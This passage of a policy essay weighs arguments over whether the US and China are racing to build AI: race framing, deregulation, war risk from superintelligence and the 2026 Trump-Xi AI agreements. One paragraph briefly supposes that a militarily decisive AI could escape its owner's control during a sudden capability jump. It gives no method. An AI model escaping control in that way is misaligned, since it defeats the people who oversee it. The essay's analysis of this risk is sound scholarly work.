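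Orlowski comes close to Ulnicane when he asks what Europe wants AI capacity for, but he is still describing a way to compete. He is also closer to the scenario than his title suggests, since it too treats being indispensable as the source of leverage. The disagreement is over whether Europe can manage without secure access to the best general models. If defending a hospital's computers requires such a model, a thriving robotics industry will help only if Europe can use it to bargain for access. ASML is the obvious example of a company that others cannot replace, and in the scenario Washington tries to take it for that reason.

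## Where the positions part and what the evidence shows

### Is there a race between states?

Ulnicane objects to how people describe competition over AI, while the White House takes the competition for granted. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, doubts that the most feared version of the race, a US-China race to superintelligence, exists. In his 2025 paper *The Most Dangerous Fiction* and a 2026 paper with three co-authors, he argues that American companies, investors and officials largely created the story of that race.

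One of those co-authors presents the evidence in Transformer. In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials that China had started a "Manhattan Project" for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most mental work as well as people, and that OpenAI needed billions in public money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, an AI company, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. Scale AI won a $249 million Defense Department deal in 2022.

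These stories show that people who warned of a race often stood to gain from it, but that doesn't make their warnings wrong. What China is doing matters more. According to Transformer, China's most comprehensive AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, never mentions AGI or superintelligence. It is mostly about getting AI into ordinary industries. The five-year plan of March 2026 promises only to "explore development paths" for general AI. The government has not gathered the country's computing power into one place, as a serious state-led attempt would require. Chinese developers also have much less money. Zhipu AI has raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone has put $13 billion into OpenAI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* concludes that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence."

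There is some evidence on the other side. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have said they want to build AGI, and *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* cites a report that AGI is now Alibaba's primary objective. Low spending may also reflect a shortage of chips more than a lack of ambition. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that China was ordering few of the American chips it could still buy because it was trying to build its own. China seems to be competing hard for independence, though not necessarily for superintelligence.

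Chinese state media also reject the race metaphor, but they have an interest in doing so because fear of losing a race is one of the main American arguments for keeping chips from China. In People's Daily, a state newspaper, China's economic planning agency compared AI to the steam engine and electricity, the description that best suits Beijing. Budgets and computing power are better evidence than either government's description of itself.

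Ó hÉigeartaigh thinks it plausible that a leader in AI could one day make its advantage permanent, but he calls the claim that China is already racing to do so fiction. His argument therefore depends on facts that could change, and a large secret Chinese project would refute it. Ulnicane's argument does not depend on those facts in the same way. She thinks a race has the wrong purpose, so she could object to a real one as much as to an imaginary one.

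Schmid, Diehl and Reuter take a middle position in *Das gefährliche Bild des „KI-Wettrüstens“* (The dangerous image of the "AI arms race"). They propose the term "geopolitical innovation race", in which networks of companies, states and research institutions compete for technological supremacy and cooperate at the same time. The proposal comes from a longer 2025 article, written with Daniel Lambach, in which they analyzed 34 strategy papers from China, the United States and the European Union. They examined what each government expected to win or lose, who took part, what motivated them, and what they thought AI was.

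All three governments moved between zero-sum and positive-sum thinking. The United States mostly stressed relative advantage, while the EU more often saw shared gains. They cared about wealth and status as well as security. A Chinese document mentioned AI weapons in the form of "killer bees", but the papers more often treated AI as a key technology for the economy and society than as a weapon. PEASEC, the research group in Darmstadt where Schmid and Reuter work, adds that opportunities to cooperate across borders "exist, but are rarely used".

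The work of Schmid and colleagues fills two gaps in Ulnicane's study of 49 documents, which left out China and did not treat national security as a separate frame. But the strategy papers they cite in their summary date from 2017 to 2021, before ChatGPT and the American chip controls. They also keep the word "race", which Ulnicane wants to drop. Their account fits most of the evidence better than hers or the White House's, because it allows for Chinese companies that want AGI, a Chinese government that mainly wants growth, and an American government that wants to stay ahead of both.

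### Does race talk weaken regulation?

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Gilad Abiri (2025), a law professor at Peking University, starts from the view that national security comes first and asks whether dropping safety rules would serve it. He uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that it would. He argues that supporters of this belief promise a lasting lead, faster innovation and greater security, and are wrong about all three. He leaves aside whether "race" is the right word.

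He disputes the idea of a lasting lead by pointing out that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9 percent to 2 percent in 13 months. If rivals catch up that fast, a country gains very little by giving up its safeguards to get ahead. A supporter of deregulation could argue from the same figures that a country with a small lead can't risk delay.

A country can keep its lead in AI under a law that delays each release by a fixed time, but may lose it under one that slows all research. Suppose, with invented numbers, that American companies are six months ahead and a law makes them test each model for two months before release. If they can work on the next model during testing, their lead falls to four months and stays there. Now suppose the law instead slows all their research by 10 percent while Chinese research continues at full speed. After five years the Americans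 have done four and a half years' work, and their six-month lead is gone.

Abiri denies that good rules slow development much, since clear rules reduce uncertainty and can attract investment. But much of the research he cites is about environmental regulation, which economists have generally found to have small effects on competitiveness, and AI regulation may be different. His security argument is stronger. Rules that require companies to screen orders for synthetic DNA, or to check whether a model helps people make biological weapons, protect the country that adopts them. Without such rules, a terrorist group could benefit from an American lead as much as the US government does.

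Ulnicane asks governments to stop thinking about AI as a contest, while Abiri argues that even a government that only wants to win should regulate AI. His argument is more likely to persuade a defense ministry. Both think that calling AI development a race has weakened regulation, but the American record only partly supports this.

In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI laws, and supporters warned that without it the country would lose to China. Lawfare quotes a technology lobbyist who said that "a fractured, state-by-state system will only slow us down." Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Transformer that in Washington you can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". The China argument got the ban through the House, but the ban did not become law. President Trump then tried to stop state regulation by executive order in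 December 2025, according to Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents*. By March 2026, with midterm elections coming and public anger at technology companies growing, he had begun to accept some regulation.

An earlier case shows how hard it is to separate the effect of the race framing from that of other lobbying. In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that SB 1047, a California bill requiring safety tests for powerful models, would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, but his main stated objection was that it singled out the largest models without considering how people would use them. The industry also had many other arguments and a lot of money.

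Officials have sometimes used the race argument to defend a decision already made. Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI on his first day in office, the same day that the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model. David Sacks, then the White House AI adviser, said R1 showed that Trump had been right, because Biden's order had held back American companies without regard to whether China would hold back its own. R1 may have made the decision easier to defend, but its release is very unlikely to have caused the decision.

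Biden's officials also saw AI development as a race with China. They restricted chip exports to China while keeping an executive order on AI at home, and Trump used the same rivalry to justify revoking that order. Companies are similarly divided. Anthropic says that beating China requires tighter export controls, while Nvidia, which sells the chips, says America wins by selling its technology to the world. The race framing can support opposite policies, so something else must explain which one people choose, and ideology and commercial interest are the obvious candidates.

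The race framing probably helps people who already want less regulation to win over others who don't much care. Measuring that effect would require finding out, for example, whether legislators who usually support technology regulation oppose it for AI because of China, which can't be determined from the cases above.

Evidence from China is mixed on Abiri's claim that competition limits regulation there as well as in the United States. Transformer reports that a Chinese participant at a Shanghai conference in 2025 said the American AI Action Plan made life very hard for people in China who were advocating safety guardrails. Yet in November 2026 China's economic planning agency announced that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems. This is only an announcement, and Beijing has its own reasons for wanting control over AI, but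 the plan still counts against Abiri's claim.

### Is the main harm neglect or danger?

Ulnicane's complaint would still stand if AI turned out to be perfectly safe and the United States won the race, but the money had gone into prestige projects while schools and hospitals got worse. If governments raced to cure cancer with powerful systems they had barely tested, she would have less to object to, at least about priorities, but people who worry mainly about accidents would be as worried as before.

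Ó hÉigeartaigh belongs to this second group. In *An AI race for strategic advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) warned that racing could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and governance, and could make conflict more likely. They considered the risks of race talk separately from those of an actual race. The distinction matters because a government that wrongly believes it is behind may cut the same corners as one that is behind. Ulnicane shares the concern about how race talk affects policy, but in her article she focuses on neglected social needs and says little about catastrophe.

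Katzke and Futerman make the most developed argument about the danger of racing. They accept, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, then ask how a rational rival would respond. If China believed that an American project was about to make its nuclear weapons useless, it would have a strong reason to stop the project first. It might attack data centers or chip factories with cyberweapons or conventional missiles, hoping to keep the war limited. The United States could avoid this risk only if China did not understand the threat, if the project stayed secret, or if China thought it could win the race itself. A project that needs so many chips and so much electricity is unlikely to stay secret. If China thought it could win, the race would be close, and the United States might lose.

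A country that got past this danger would still have to control the AI it had built. An AI able to defeat a superpower's armed forces would also threaten its owner if it escaped control. Control would be hardest to keep during the sudden jump in ability needed for a military advantage. Even if the country kept control, whoever commanded the system would have enormous power at home. Katzke and Futerman think American democracy might not survive that, especially since a race would require speed and secrecy.

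This argument is strong because it uses the racers' own assumptions, but it applies much less to a world where AI improves gradually and no one can win a war with it. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that a country can seek a general technological advantage without racing to superintelligence. Their position is therefore compatible with much of the policy Ulnicane criticizes. A government could follow their advice by stopping short of superintelligence and still spend its research budget on staying ahead of China in everything else.

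*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* describes a danger that exists even if nobody is close to winning. AI capability is harder to measure than planes and missiles, which spies can count, so two countries could each enter a crisis believing they were stronger. Either might also fear that the other was about to pull ahead. The political scientist James Fearon is less worried, because he thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against superintelligence. But a government could still act in a crisis on a mistaken belief that its forces were threatened.

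Both kinds of harm can occur together, but they call for different remedies. Ulnicane wants governments to redirect money and bring more people into decisions. Katzke and Futerman want a way to check that no country is building superintelligence. A very successful program of AI for medicine might satisfy Ulnicane while funding the more powerful general models that worry Katzke and Futerman.

People can test her complaint with ordinary evidence, by checking budgets to see whether schools lost out to AI, although her study of policy documents did not do this. A war over superintelligence has no precedent to study, so the argument about one rests on reasoning about what governments would do. But the possible loss is so much greater that a government can take the risk seriously without thinking war likely.

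### Can rivals cooperate?

Verity Harding's hopeful view of the space race rests largely on the Outer Space Treaty of 1967. In *Lessons from history*, Harding (2020) writes that the treaty declared space exploration "the province of all mankind" and made astronauts envoys of humanity first and of their countries second. It also bars countries from claiming the Moon as territory and from putting nuclear weapons in orbit.

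The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to the Outer Space Treaty in 1967, two years before the Moon landing, while both were still trying to get there first. This is evidence against the idea that governments must give up a race before they can cooperate. The contest Ulnicane criticizes and the diplomacy Harding admires both took place in the 1960s, and the rivals needed little trust to agree on a short list of things that neither would do.

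Harding regards the treaty's modesty as a strength, since its drafters did not wait until they could foresee everything. She admits that they did not expect space travel to become cheap or private companies such as SpaceX to take it up, and that the treaty offers little help with space debris. The failure to anticipate private companies matters especially for AI, where private developers build the most powerful systems and governments are often their customers. An AI treaty would also be harder to monitor, because a rocket launch is much easier to see than a change in how a data center uses its chips.

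Harding's project at Cambridge has since collected other opinions in the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026), an anthology whose contributors agree less than its title suggests. Harding dislikes the arms race comparison but considers competition between nations inevitable. The war historian Lawrence Freedman argues that domestic pressures can lock states into competition as much as genuine strategic need can. Taro Kono, a former Japanese foreign minister, warns that middle powers can lose influence if they become complacent about technology, a fear close to the one behind *Europe 2031*. Anne Bouverot and Martin Tisné, France's envoys for the 2025 Paris AI summit, are closest to Ulnicane, as they reject the race framing altogether and want AI policy to aim at public benefit.

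The project has also produced some evidence on cooperation outside the two superpowers. In *Beyond the AI arms race*, Turobov (2026) reports on 1,041 policy documents from nine international bodies, including the United Nations, NATO and the African Union. The bodies had similar priorities, such as data protection, preparing workers for AI and using it in health care, although he had expected them to split along geopolitical lines. They differed in how they pursued these priorities. To make AI decisions open to challenge, for example, the Asia-Pacific group APEC relies on officials who approve a system before use, while the Southeast Asian group ASEAN wants people to know when AI affects a decision about them.

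Turobov concludes that countries can cooperate on particular problems without adopting the same rules, which supports Ulnicane's proposal to start from disease or climate change. But a government gives up little by signing a document in favor of health care. A shared laboratory would be a harder test, because members would have to agree on who pays and who gets to use the machines. Even a European "CERN for AI" would not show that the United States and China could share a laboratory, because its members would be countries that are already allies.

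The meetings between Trump and Xi Jinping in 2026 are a more direct test. After a three-day summit in Washington in September, the two governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House called it a "Super Intelligence" dialogue, using Trump's preferred name for AI, while the Chinese government called it an AI dialogue, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, reported no major breakthroughs, though the two sides also agreed to sign a memorandum on military crisis communications. By 11 November, Bessent had said that the dialogue had begun, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from Sputnik, a Russian state news agency.

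Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports Bessent's statement afterwards that the two had agreed people should always take part in military decisions that use AI. He left the scope unclear, speaking first of "any military decisions" and then of "major military actions", a narrower phrase that could exclude many drone strikes. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) also mentions an agreement on "minimum guardrails" but doesn't specify them.

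The United States and China continued to compete throughout. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips in foreign data centers that Chinese companies can rent. At the summit, Trump opposed global rules on AI while Xi called for coordination on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Bessent said the agreement on weapons had nothing to do with competition, and that American laboratories still had to keep their lead.

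So far this looks more like Harding's space race than Ulnicane's alternative, because the two countries have agreed on a few limits but remain rivals. An incident channel could be very useful if an AI system run by one country attacked computers in the other and both governments had to work out quickly whether the attack was deliberate. But nothing the two governments have announced would slow the development of powerful models or direct AI toward disease and poverty. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) thought the new chip restrictions and an unfinished tariff deal could test even the present goodwill.

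Skeptics expect cheating on any agreement to limit AI. NIPP, an American defense think tank, argues that China favors AI arms control because it is behind and because it expects the United States to obey an agreement that China would ignore. Such claims about Chinese intentions are hard to prove, but the concern is reasonable on either side. A Chinese official could equally doubt the intentions of a country that negotiates on safety in the same week that it tightens chip restrictions.

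Katzke and Futerman think inspectors could check an agreement not to build superintelligence, because such a project would be easy to distinguish from civilian AI and would stand apart from the rest of the economy. Their argument was already doubtful when they made it in 2024. OpenAI and other companies say they are aiming for superintelligence, and train their models in the same kind of data centers that serve paying customers. The Shenzhen agreement has a simpler version of the problem, because an inspector who found a soldier at the controls would still not know whether he had made the decision or just pressed the button when the AI told him to.
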